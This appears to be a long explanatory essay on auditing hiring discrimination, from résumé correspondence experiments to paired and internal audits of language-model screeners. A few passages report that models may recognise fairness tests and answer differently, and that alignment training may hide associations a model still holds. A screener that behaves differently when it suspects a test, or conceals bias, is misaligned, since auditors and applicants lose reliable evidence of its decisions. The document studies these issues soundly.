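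Names also signal social class. The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found in California birth records that distinctively Black names were more common in poorer areas and among children of less educated parents. In a New York example from Gaddis, about 92% of boys named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of boys named Jabari. Only 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'. An employer who rejects an applicant named DaQuan may therefore be reacting to race, class or both.

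Survey respondents infer social class from names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) combined five surveys with 11,530 respondents. On average, respondents thought that people with Black-associated names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White-associated names. When told the person's education, respondents still assigned people with Black-associated names to a lower class, although the difference was much smaller for graduates of Ivy League universities.

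It's less clear that employers act on these impressions. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that class explained their results. Butler and Homola's *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* combined an experiment using many names with public records about people who have those names. Crabtree and colleagues report that it found no sign that socioeconomic signals influenced the responses. This doesn't contradict the survey findings, because people can form an impression when a researcher asks for one and ignore it when they answer an email. But employers' beliefs about people with a given name may not match the public records.

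Names can also signal characteristics besides class. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names that people associated with the same race and gender. Johfre found that most of 228 American names also signalled age, and that people were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White. These findings also matter for language models, which may associate a name with more than one characteristic.

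Researchers can test names in advance to find pairs that differ in perceived race but little else, but the names that people recognise most reliably often have the strongest class associations. In Gaddis's survey, respondents identified 92% of the Black-associated names from the least educated quarter of mothers as Black, but only 60% of those from the most educated quarter. Researchers who choose names that signal race clearly will therefore tend to signal low social class too. Using many names at least lets them check whether the gap depends on the names' class associations.

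An experiment with distinctively Black names, even perfectly chosen ones, may not show how employers treat most Black applicants, whose names reveal less about their race. Only 19% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name more common among Black than White children.

### Adding information to rule out other explanations

Another remedy is to state in the application what the employer might otherwise infer from the name. If both applications mention a degree from the same university, the employer has less reason to guess the applicants' education from their names. This works only if the employer reads that part of the application.

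*Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* (Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos, 2024) illustrates the problem with an experiment in which Daniel Butler and David Broockman emailed US state legislators under White-associated and Black-associated names. Legislators might have ignored Black senders because they assumed the senders supported the other party. To rule this out, Butler and Broockman wrote in some of the emails that the sender supported the legislator's own party. But legislators could see the sender's name in their inbox, and they learned the sender's party only if they opened the email.

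Suppose an experiment emails 100 legislators, who learn the sender's party only if they open the email. Sixty open it whatever the name, 10 open it only if the name is White-associated, and 30 never open it. The 60 reply equally often to both names, and five of the 10 reply to the White sender, so the experiment finds a gap of five points. The whole gap comes from legislators who would not have learned the Black sender's party. They may have ignored the Black sender because of race or because they guessed the wrong party. The gap is therefore not evidence that legislators discriminate by race even when they know the sender's party.

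Unopened emails can also make the experiment understate discrimination among the people who read the message. If 60 of 100 legislators open the email regardless of the sender's name, and those 60 reply to Black senders 10 percentage points less often, the gap across all 100 is only six points.

In both cases the experiment correctly measures the total effect of the name on replies. It goes wrong only when the researcher uses the extra information to isolate one reason for that effect. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos propose putting the party in the subject line, so that legislators see it along with the name. If that would look unnatural, the researcher can write the email so that the name is unlikely to affect whether anyone opens it, which gives a minimum estimate of the gap among legislators who see both facts. The same problem arises in an experiment that uses a degree to rule out assumptions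 about class if a recruiter discards the application on seeing the name, before reading about the degree.

### Can a researcher change only race?

These remedies assume that race is separable from everything else about a person, at least in principle. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects that assumption.

Many researchers and courts define discrimination by asking whether the employer would have acted differently if the applicant had been of another race and everything else had been the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl took almost exactly that wording from a court decision, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, to support a causal theory of discrimination (Phenomenal World, 2019). In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this definition is wrong because it treats race as a label that a researcher could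 detach from one of two otherwise identical people. In her view, social meanings and practices make racial categories what they are, so race would not remain if everything associated with it were removed.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. Whether an employer discriminated is therefore not a purely causal question. Answering it requires an account of what the racial categories mean in a particular society and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings.

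Identical résumé details can have different implications for different applicants. For example, if researchers give a 60-year-old applicant the same short work history as a 30-year-old, an employer may reasonably wonder what the older applicant has been doing for three decades. Neumark notes that this is a known problem in experiments on age discrimination.

Experimenters reply that they vary only apparent race and measure how employers respond to it. This answers the objection that the experiment is impossible, but doesn't settle what the result means. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view among researchers is that the effect of race is the effect of *perceiving* race, and researchers commonly equate that effect with disparate treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann emphasise the importance of this second step, which allows an experiment to establish or discredit a claim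 of discrimination in court.

The disagreement affects the choice of cue. A researcher who sees class as a confounder will look for Black-associated names that suggest a middle-class background. On Kohler-Hausmann's account, assumptions about class may be part of what it means to be perceived as Black in the United States, so removing them could remove some of the discrimination. The objection barely weakens a finding that employers prefer Emily to Lakisha, since both sides can agree that the names changed the employers' decisions. It matters more for a finding of no gap, which may show only that employers did not respond to a signal of race from which class associations had been removed.

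### Discrimination before the application

A correspondence experiment usually ends with the first reply, and the result depends on which kind of reply researchers count. Neumark and Rich report both callbacks and immediate interview invitations from a Belgian experiment. Applicants with Belgian names received callbacks 32.9% of the time, and applicants with Turkish names were 8.2 percentage points less likely to receive one. For immediate invitations, the rate for Belgian names was 19.0% and the gap was 5.6 points.

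Correspondence experiments also start with finished résumés, so they can miss the effects of earlier discrimination on applicants' qualifications. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case before the US Supreme Court, a company required a high-school diploma for transfers between jobs. Black and White employees with the same education had the same opportunities, so a test with matched résumés would have found no discrimination. But the diploma had no bearing on whether people could do the jobs, and Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in schools. The Court ruled against the company.

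Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, developed a way to measure the discrimination that a correspondence experiment misses. They call the effect that the experiment does measure direct discrimination. Systemic discrimination arises when direct discrimination elsewhere has already changed something relevant to the decision, such as an applicant's experience. Total discrimination includes both. A researcher has to choose which earlier decisions to include, and a correspondence experiment on hiring includes none. Their alternative, the *iterated audit*, measures direct discrimination at each stage and then estimates how much the earlier stages affect the later one.

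Bohren and colleagues first applied the method to hiring at car dealers and related companies, where Kline and colleagues had found especially large gaps. Among fictitious applicants with no work experience, those with White-associated names were 13 percentage points (90%) more likely to receive a callback. One previous job raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 10 points and reduced the racial gap to 4 points, so an ordinary experiment with experienced applicants would have found fairly mild discrimination. But Black applicants would have had more trouble getting that first job. Bohren and colleagues estimated that this earlier disadvantage accounted for about half of total discrimination in the second round of hiring.

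Small differences in hiring rates can accumulate over repeated applications. Suppose each application has a 10% chance of leading to a first job for White applicants and a 5% chance for Black applicants. After ten applications, 65% of the White applicants and 40% of the Black applicants have found work. If experience raises the chance of a later callback by 10 percentage points, this 25-point difference adds 2.5 points to the racial gap in later callbacks, even if every later employer ignores race. The difference in experience is only 5 points after one application, and it is under 5 points after sixty, because nearly everyone has found work by then. Bohren and colleagues likewise found that systemic discrimination was greatest in places with an intermediate number of vacancies.

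Their estimate is less direct than an ordinary callback gap. They combined the experimental results with a count of local vacancies and a survey asking hiring managers how often callbacks lead to jobs, rather than following applicants from a first job to a second. The share they attribute to earlier discrimination is therefore less certain than the callback gaps.

An earlier version of the paper describes an experiment with hiring managers that needed fewer such steps. Bohren and colleagues prepared three sets of résumés. The first had White-associated names and the work experience typical of White applicants, the second had Black-associated names and that same experience, and the third had Black-associated names and the lesser experience that Black applicants would have had after discrimination in entry-level hiring. The managers rated the first two sets about equally, but they rated the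 third about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the first, even though the researchers had told them how the difference in experience arose.

The final version reports a similar comparison for gender, using recommendation letters. The researchers gave fictitious résumés male or female names and had a language model write a letter for each. The language of the letters differed noticeably between men and women. Real hiring managers then estimated each applicant's chance of being hired and likely wage. With the same letter, men and women fared about equally. When each applicant had the letter written for their own gender, the managers rated men substantially more likely to be hired and estimated their wage to be 21% higher. Because the candidates were fictitious and a language model wrote all the letters, the result does not show how much human referees contribute to gender gaps in actual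 hiring. But it shows that a matched test of the final decision can find almost no gap when the disparity comes from the documents the test holds constant.

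## The case for judging a model by its decisions in paired tests

People who favour paired tests focus on the harm they want to prevent, such as an applicant losing an interview because the screener answers No. The applicant loses the interview regardless of how the model reached that answer. If a different name would have produced a Yes, the applicant has been wronged, and nobody needs to understand the model's internals to know it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) sets out the premise that two otherwise identical people from different groups should receive similar decisions, and that different treatment is evidence of improper discrimination.

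A paired test can rule out applicants' qualifications as the cause of a gap in ratings, as a study of teacher hiring shows. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5, and first compared the ratings by race. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than White applicants, but White applicants more often received at least a 4. The estimates were imprecise, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the differences came from the model or from the applicants' qualifications. They then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar details while keeping the qualifications the same. GPT-3.5 and seven other models rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones. The models also generally rated the Black,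 Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones, although the gaps were smaller in Mistral's models.

### What changes when the decision maker is a model

A few replies from a human employer can't show whether that employer discriminates, but an auditor can test a single model on as many pairs of applicants as the budget allows. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 Black-White pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 2.4. For an employer choosing a screener, this result about one product is more useful than an average over a labour market.

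The auditor can also submit the same résumé under both names and see which decisions change. But many models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the prompt does not. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), one small model, Ministral-3, gave a different pain rating in 35% of comparisons between two runs of an identical prompt. An auditor who counted every changed answer as bias would have badly misjudged the model. Young and Matthews call the rate of change between identical prompts the noise floor, and compare it with the rate of change when the patient's identity differs.

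Auditors can often obtain more than a yes or no. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, recorded the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" or "no" and converted it into a score:

*p* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

score = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose *p* is 0.90 for one version of an application and 0.95 for the other. The model would probably answer Yes to both, but the scores are 2.20 and 2.94, so the auditor can see a difference that doesn't appear in the answers. A score difference of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a Yes to 73%. Someone who cares only about decisions should treat a score difference as a warning, since it harms an applicant only if it changes an answer or the employer ranks people by score.

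Tamkin and colleagues used this score to test Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, from job offers and mortgages to organ transplants. They filled a template for each decision with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts. The model favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60, relative to a baseline of a 60-year-old white man. When only a name signalled race, the effects of race were smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal removed much of the difference. The test did not require deploying Claude for any of these decisions, whereas a correspondence experiment needs employers who are already hiring.

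Tests on models also waste no recruiter's time, and they are cheap. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 answers from commercially hosted models. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-written résumés can't keep up with systems that companies retrain frequently, so they use language models to write the test résumés. But a model asked to change an applicant's gender may also change how qualified the applicant sounds. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, try to prevent this by writing neutral résumés first and adding the cues in a separate step.

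### Which threats to validity remain

Testing a model avoids some of the problems with experiments on human employers. Paired résumés don't have to differ to avoid suspicion, applications don't compete if the model processes them separately, and the model receives the name and qualifications together, whereas an employer may see the name on an email and never open it.

Auditors still need a cue that signals the intended group, but they can check whether a cue works by asking the model which group it suggests. Gaebler and colleagues found that the models usually identified the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. In a similar check by Keita and colleagues, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions of résumés in at least 98.5% of answers, but the White versions in only 8%, mostly because they answered that the race was unclear. A gap between Black and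 White versions in that study may therefore partly reflect a difference between résumés that signal a race to the model and résumés that don't.

Names also carry associations with class and age, and auditors who use richer cues can introduce new differences. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, the male and female versions of a résumé differed in their descriptions as well as their names. A man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". To separate the two influences, the researchers combined each set of names, titles and pronouns with each set of descriptions across 300 résumés. When prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, three of four models gave salary estimates 1.2% to 1.5% higher because of the male name, title and pronouns alone. When prompted to act as a senior expert with fairness training, only one did. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in every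 case. Much of the pay gap in the main experiment therefore comes from the descriptions, which an employer might consider relevant to the job.

Another problem is that models may suspect they are being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) showed five models four copies of a profile under names associated with different races and asked for a ranking. The models ranked the copies equal every time. When the researchers later asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of answers. The models also tied copies that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may be a sensible response to identical candidates. Either way, an auditor can't tell from the ties how the models would rank real applicants. Showing a model one résumé at a time at least leaves it no second copy to compare.

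Changing the decision maker does nothing to answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection that race is not a detachable label.

### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

Wang and colleagues conducted the broadest hiring experiment. They used US government data to generate 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of American employment. Each candidate's résumé had eight versions, which explicitly stated the person's gender, race (Black or White) and whether they had a disability. The researchers then drew 400 pairs per occupation and asked each of 29 models to choose one candidate from each pair, for a total of 70,800 choices per model.

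The two candidates always had different qualifications, so this was a randomised experiment rather than a paired test in the strict sense. The researchers separated the effects with a regression:

ln[P(choose *i*) / P(choose *j*)] = β₁ · Δfemale + β₂ · ΔBlack + β₃ · Δdisabled + effects of qualifications and order,

where Δ is the difference between candidates *i* and *j*. Each β gives the effect of a label on the odds when everything else is equal. The table converts these effects into percentages and sets them beside a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments with human employers.

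| | Pre-trained models | Instruction-tuned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women compared with men** | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| **Black compared with White candidates** | +2% | +8% | −32% |
| **Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates** | −3% | −6% | −41% |

The nine pre-trained models had learned only to predict text. The twenty instruction-tuned models also had alignment training and are the kind an employer would use. All twenty favoured women and eighteen favoured Black candidates, but their results on disability were mixed, and the 6% penalty is an average. If a man and a woman are equally qualified, 13% higher odds for the woman mean that the model chooses her about 53 times in 100 and him 47 times.

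The comparison with human employers is rough because employers could call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one, and because most experiments on employers signal race through names. The difference for race is still too large to dismiss, since the models' racial preference runs in the opposite direction from the employers'.

To find out where the effects come from, Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with their own pre-trained versions. Alignment training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The researchers conclude that alignment amplifies the role of all three characteristics. That is correct for a choice between equally qualified candidates, but the same training also increased the effect of every qualification by 235% to 352%, because the pre-trained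 models had been choosing almost at random. The effects of gender and race grew slightly more than those of the qualifications, and the effect of disability grew much less. Measured against the value of a year's work experience, the disability penalty fell from about 0.37 years to 0.22.

Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled candidates did worse because alignment data contain little about disability. In the safety-related training data of Olmo-3, the one model family with fully open data, material arguing for equal treatment was 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. Their measurements of the model's layers also support this explanation. It is plausible, but testing it properly would require retraining a model with more material about disability.

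### Unequal variance and unstated traits

The Heckman-Siegelman criticism of experiments on human employers depends on what employers guess about qualities the résumé omits, and on random errors in those guesses. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text makes no such random errors, so the criticism doesn't apply in its original form. But a model may still use group membership to fill in what the résumé omits, and the size of the gap between groups may then depend on the résumé.

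Wang and colleagues found a pattern that resembles statistical discrimination by human employers. Some of their résumés listed no work experience and also lacked the descriptions of skills that normally accompany a job. For these candidates, the advantage for women fell from 15% to 10% in odds, and the penalty for disability rose from 7% to 11%. The advantage for Black candidates also shrank, but by too little to rule out chance.

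The models also gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for general skills. Neumark's test is evidence against unequal variance as the explanation, because unequal variance would increase the effect of every qualification by the same proportion. For women, the effect of general skills was 67% larger, while the effects of education and work experience were only 4% to 5% larger and the effect of technology skills was the same.

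An auditor who tests résumés of only one quality level can be misled. A rough calculation from the study's coefficients suggests that disabled candidates with skills one standard deviation below average had odds about 18% lower than similar non-disabled candidates. With skills one standard deviation above average, their odds were about 7% higher. An auditor who used only strong résumés could conclude that the models favour disabled people. Neumark's remedy of varying the résumés' quality takes very little effort with a model.

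### Other audits from 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* kept closer to the classic design. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, it used four pairs of profiles, with each pair identical except for the name, and asked the models whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. Nine of the thirteen models released since 2024 favoured Black-named candidates by a statistically significant margin, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The largest gap, 3.0 points, was in the small Llama-3.1-8B, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had none. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8.

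Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They planned 36 comparisons in advance, and none remained significant after correction. In their yes-or-no hiring test, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval of less than half a point on either side. On a five-point rating scale, Black-named applicants had an advantage of 0.05 points, which was barely distinguishable from zero before correction. This is good evidence of near-equal treatment for these names and profiles, but each field had only twelve basic profiles, so the result may not extend to a varied pool of applicants.

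Young and Matthews applied the method to medicine, where doctors have often undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as extended reasoning switched on or off. They gave each configuration descriptions of patients in pain, changing only race and sex, and asked for a pain rating and a decision about opioids. Most of the evidence comes from 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier study. These cases used ten names for each group, so one unusual name could not be mistaken for a difference between groups.

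None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction within individual models, and all six favoured Black patients. Changing the patient's identity changed an answer only slightly more often than repeating the same question did, typically by half a percentage point.

Young and Matthews also ran equivalence tests. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less certain, because for nine of the 238 comparisons the researchers could not rule out a difference of ten percentage points in how often the model offered the drug. About half of the configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, which left little room for any other group to be offered one more often.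 The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity, since the share of White men who received the higher dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

### Why the findings point in different directions

One reason is that the studies measure different decisions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models from 2023 and 2024 three questions about the same 120 résumés. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they rated women as more qualified. But most of them offered women less money, although the overall difference was less than 3%.

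Differences in units exaggerate some disagreements. Wang and colleagues' 13% preference looks much larger than the gaps of up to three points between racial groups in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. But if that preference applied to separate yes-or-no decisions, it would raise a 50% acceptance rate to about 53%, and a 95% rate by only half a point.

Training explains part of the remaining disagreement. Wang and colleagues' matched models are the best evidence, because each comparison holds the architecture constant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* proposes that early models copied the preference for White applicants in their training text, that later alignment reversed it, and that the newest methods are bringing the gap towards zero. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap.

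But the first stage of that history rests on a single model, GPT-3.5, and other studies from the same period contradict it. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and racial minorities among teaching applicants, and Tamkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 2.0. The two GPT-3.5 studies may have used different versions of the model, and they also set different tasks. Gaebler and colleagues supplied full résumés and interview transcripts and asked for a rating, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* supplied a short profile and asked for one word. Recent models aren't all neutral either. GPT-5 was among those that favoured women in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The format of the question, the surrounding context and the choice of cue can all change the result, so an employer can't safely infer a model's bias from its release date.

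### Where the view is weakest

A paired test can't show that a model makes good decisions. A screener that chose applicants at random would have no decision gap on average, and Wang and colleagues' pre-trained models came close to choosing at random. They had the smallest demographic effects in the study, but qualifications affected their decisions so little that no employer would want to use them. An employer therefore needs separate evidence that a screener can identify suitable applicants.

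Identical treatment may also be the wrong standard for some groups. Wang and colleagues point out that American disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations as well as avoid discrimination. A model that treated disabled and non-disabled applicants identically would pass a paired test, even if the fair decision was to allow for a barrier the disabled applicant had faced.

The most serious weakness of paired tests is that they can miss bias based on information the auditor leaves unchanged. If the employer's software deletes names and pronouns before the model receives a résumé, a test that swaps names is bound to find no gap. When Gaebler and colleagues removed this information from their real applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed, and the models could still infer applicants' race and gender accurately from the remaining text.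 A model could mark people down based on such an inference, and a test that only swapped names would never detect it.

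## The case for auditing a model's internal representations

A deployed résumé screener will read documents and follow instructions that no auditor tried in advance. Supporters of internal audits therefore argue that an employer should examine the model's internal computations about applicants as well as its answers. If the activations for one group resemble those for less competent people, the employer can learn of the problem before an untested prompt leads to unfair rejections.

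Supporters also distrust unbiased answers from models that have had alignment training. This training rewards a model for what it writes, so the model may learn not to express an association that its activations still contain. Fuentes and Mueller compare this to subconscious bias in people. They note that adversarial prompts and further training have brought back other behaviours that developers had trained out of models, but they don't show that this happens with hiring bias. They conclude that behavioural tests are necessary but may not be sufficient, and recommend using both kinds of audit.

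The argument depends on the auditor's ability to read activations, and some audits that researchers describe as representational don't read them. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) had a model trained on hospital notes fill in blanks in sentences from real notes. The model gave words such as "requested" and "agreed" a lower probability when the patient was a Black man than when he was a White man. Those probabilities are part of the model's output, so the finding is an elicited association, not a difference in internal representations.

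### Association tests on word embeddings

Before today's language models, many systems represented each word by an embedding, a fixed list of numbers learned from the words appearing near it in a large body of text. Embeddings of words with similar meanings point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure this similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

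The best-known test for bias in embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words such as "flower" and "pleasant". *Science* published the final version of their paper in 2017. For each name *w*, the auditor calculates

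s(*w*) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

and then compares two sets of names:

d = (average s for the first set − average s for the second set) / standard deviation of s over all the names.

Suppose s is 0.08 for Emily, 0.06 for Greg, 0.01 for Lakisha and −0.01 for Jamal. The average for Emily and Greg is 0.07 higher than the average for Lakisha and Jamal, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.036, so d is about 1.9, close to its maximum of 2. If every association were a tenth as strong, d would be the same, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. A large d therefore means that the two sets separate cleanly, even if the associations are weak. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the auditor reshuffles the names between the sets and counts how often a random grouping produces a larger difference.

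Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to a widely used embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text. With the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the effect size (d) was 1.50 in favour of the White-associated names. The embedding made no hiring decisions, so they overstate this result when they present it as a replication of the hiring experiment. They assumed that closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an interview invitation. In a related test, the gender associations of 50 occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual share of women in those jobs. The embedding had absorbed labour statistics along with prejudice, and an auditor can't tell from a score alone which of the two it reflects.

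The test also has statistical weaknesses. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that the test can confirm a particular stereotype but can't prove its absence.

### A debiased embedding that kept its associations

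In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender bias from embeddings. They measured a word's bias by its projection on a gender direction,

bias(*w*) = **w** · (**he** − **she**),

and set this to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition. "Nurse" then had no more in common with "she" than with "he".

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender bias remained in word embeddings after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words before debiasing and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% of the time after. A classifier trained on 1,000 previously biased words identified the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after debiasing, down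 from 98.3%. For example, "nurse" had moved away from "she" but remained close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Some of this clustering may reflect subject matter more than gender. The strongest female-associated words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" and the strongest male-associated ones "rookie" and "training camp", so an algorithm that separated clothing and childcare from sport would have scored well. The clustering still counts against the debiasing method, because a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from such groupings without using any explicitly gendered word, as Gonen and Goldberg warn.

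Supporters of internal audits often cite this result as evidence that a superficial fix can hide bias. But the result also shows a weakness in internal audits, because the measure that the debiased embedding passed was an internal one. An auditor who finds no bias along one direction still knows little about bias along the others.

### What a probe can establish

In a language model, a word's activations depend on the text before it, so auditors can't simply look the word up. One common approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property such as the applicant's gender. A linear probe computes

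P(woman) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*))),

where **h** is the activations and training sets the values of **w** and *b*. If the probe correctly identifies gender in 95% of résumés that it did not see in training, the auditor can say that gender is decodable from the activations.

A powerful probe may score well by memorising examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and training probes to predict these labels. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The complex probe's result was much weaker evidence about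 the model, despite its slightly higher accuracy on the real task. An auditor of the screener could run a similar check by assigning each first name to one of two arbitrary groups and training a probe to tell the groups apart.

Researchers still disagree about how to build such controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that Hewitt and Liang's random task is unlike natural language because it would require "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. But the paper agrees that probes need controls, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to check probes.

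Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed from its final activations every direction that helped a linear classifier identify a grammatical property, then checked whether BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

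| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of speech** | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| **Names of people, places and so on** | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| **Start of a phrase** | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could find the starts of phrases fairly well, but BERT predicted words just as accurately without that information. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing the information did lower its accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 points for removing random directions. BERT may also have used the information in earlier layers. These results suggest that probe accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model relies on a property at a given point.

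A successful gender probe is therefore weak evidence that a screener is biased. Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes for race on three language models in *Tracing the Latent Threads*. They likewise argue that representing race is not inherently a problem, and that bias arises when a model uses that representation in a task where race is irrelevant.

### Mean differences and steering

Auditors can also find a direction without training a probe. They average the model's internal representations, which contain thousands of numbers per text, for each of two groups of texts, then subtract one average from the other. Fuentes and Mueller did this with expert and novice sentences.

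Suppose the expert sentences average (4, 3) and the novice sentences average (1, −1). The expertise vector is **e** = (3, 4), which has length 5. If the White-named copy of a résumé has activations (5, 2) and the Black-named copy has (4.5, 2), their scores are

(5 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 4.6 and (4.5 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 4.3.

The expert and novice averages are 5 points apart on this scale, so the name has moved the score by 6% of that gap. This percentage is more informative than the raw score, whose size depends on the model and the layer.

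Steering the model by adding 5**e** to its activations raises the score by 25 points, more than eighty times the 0.3-point shift that the name caused. If the answers change, the auditor has shown that the direction can influence them, but not that a shift of 0.3 would.

### Tracing an effect through the model

Causal mediation analysis avoids oversized interventions by using only values the model produces on ordinary text. The method comes from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine, where a drug might improve health directly but also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on health. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats parts of a language model like the aspirin, as intermediate steps through which the input can affect the output.

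They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the next word. "He" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the replacement is the proportional change in the ratio:

13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, the researcher leaves "nurse" in the sentence but sets that neuron to the value it would have for "man". If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1. To measure the direct effect, the researcher does the reverse, changing the word to "man" but holding the neuron at its value for "nurse".

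Vig and colleagues found that a fairly small part of the network accounted for much of the effect, and that some components amplified it while others suppressed it. However, the total effect does not measure bias. A model that assigned equal probability to "he" and "she" after "nurse" would still have a total effect of about 12, because "he" is the correct pronoun for "man".

An auditor could apply the method to the screener by running both copies of a résumé, transferring the activations at one point from one run to the other, and recording the change in the score for Yes. This could reveal offsetting biases that a paired test would miss. If one component penalised Black-named applicants and another compensated for it, the tested résumés would show no decision gap, but the two effects might not cancel out under a different prompt. This possibility lends some support to the worry about hidden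 bias, although only actual cases could show how often it arises.

### Looking for features without choosing them first

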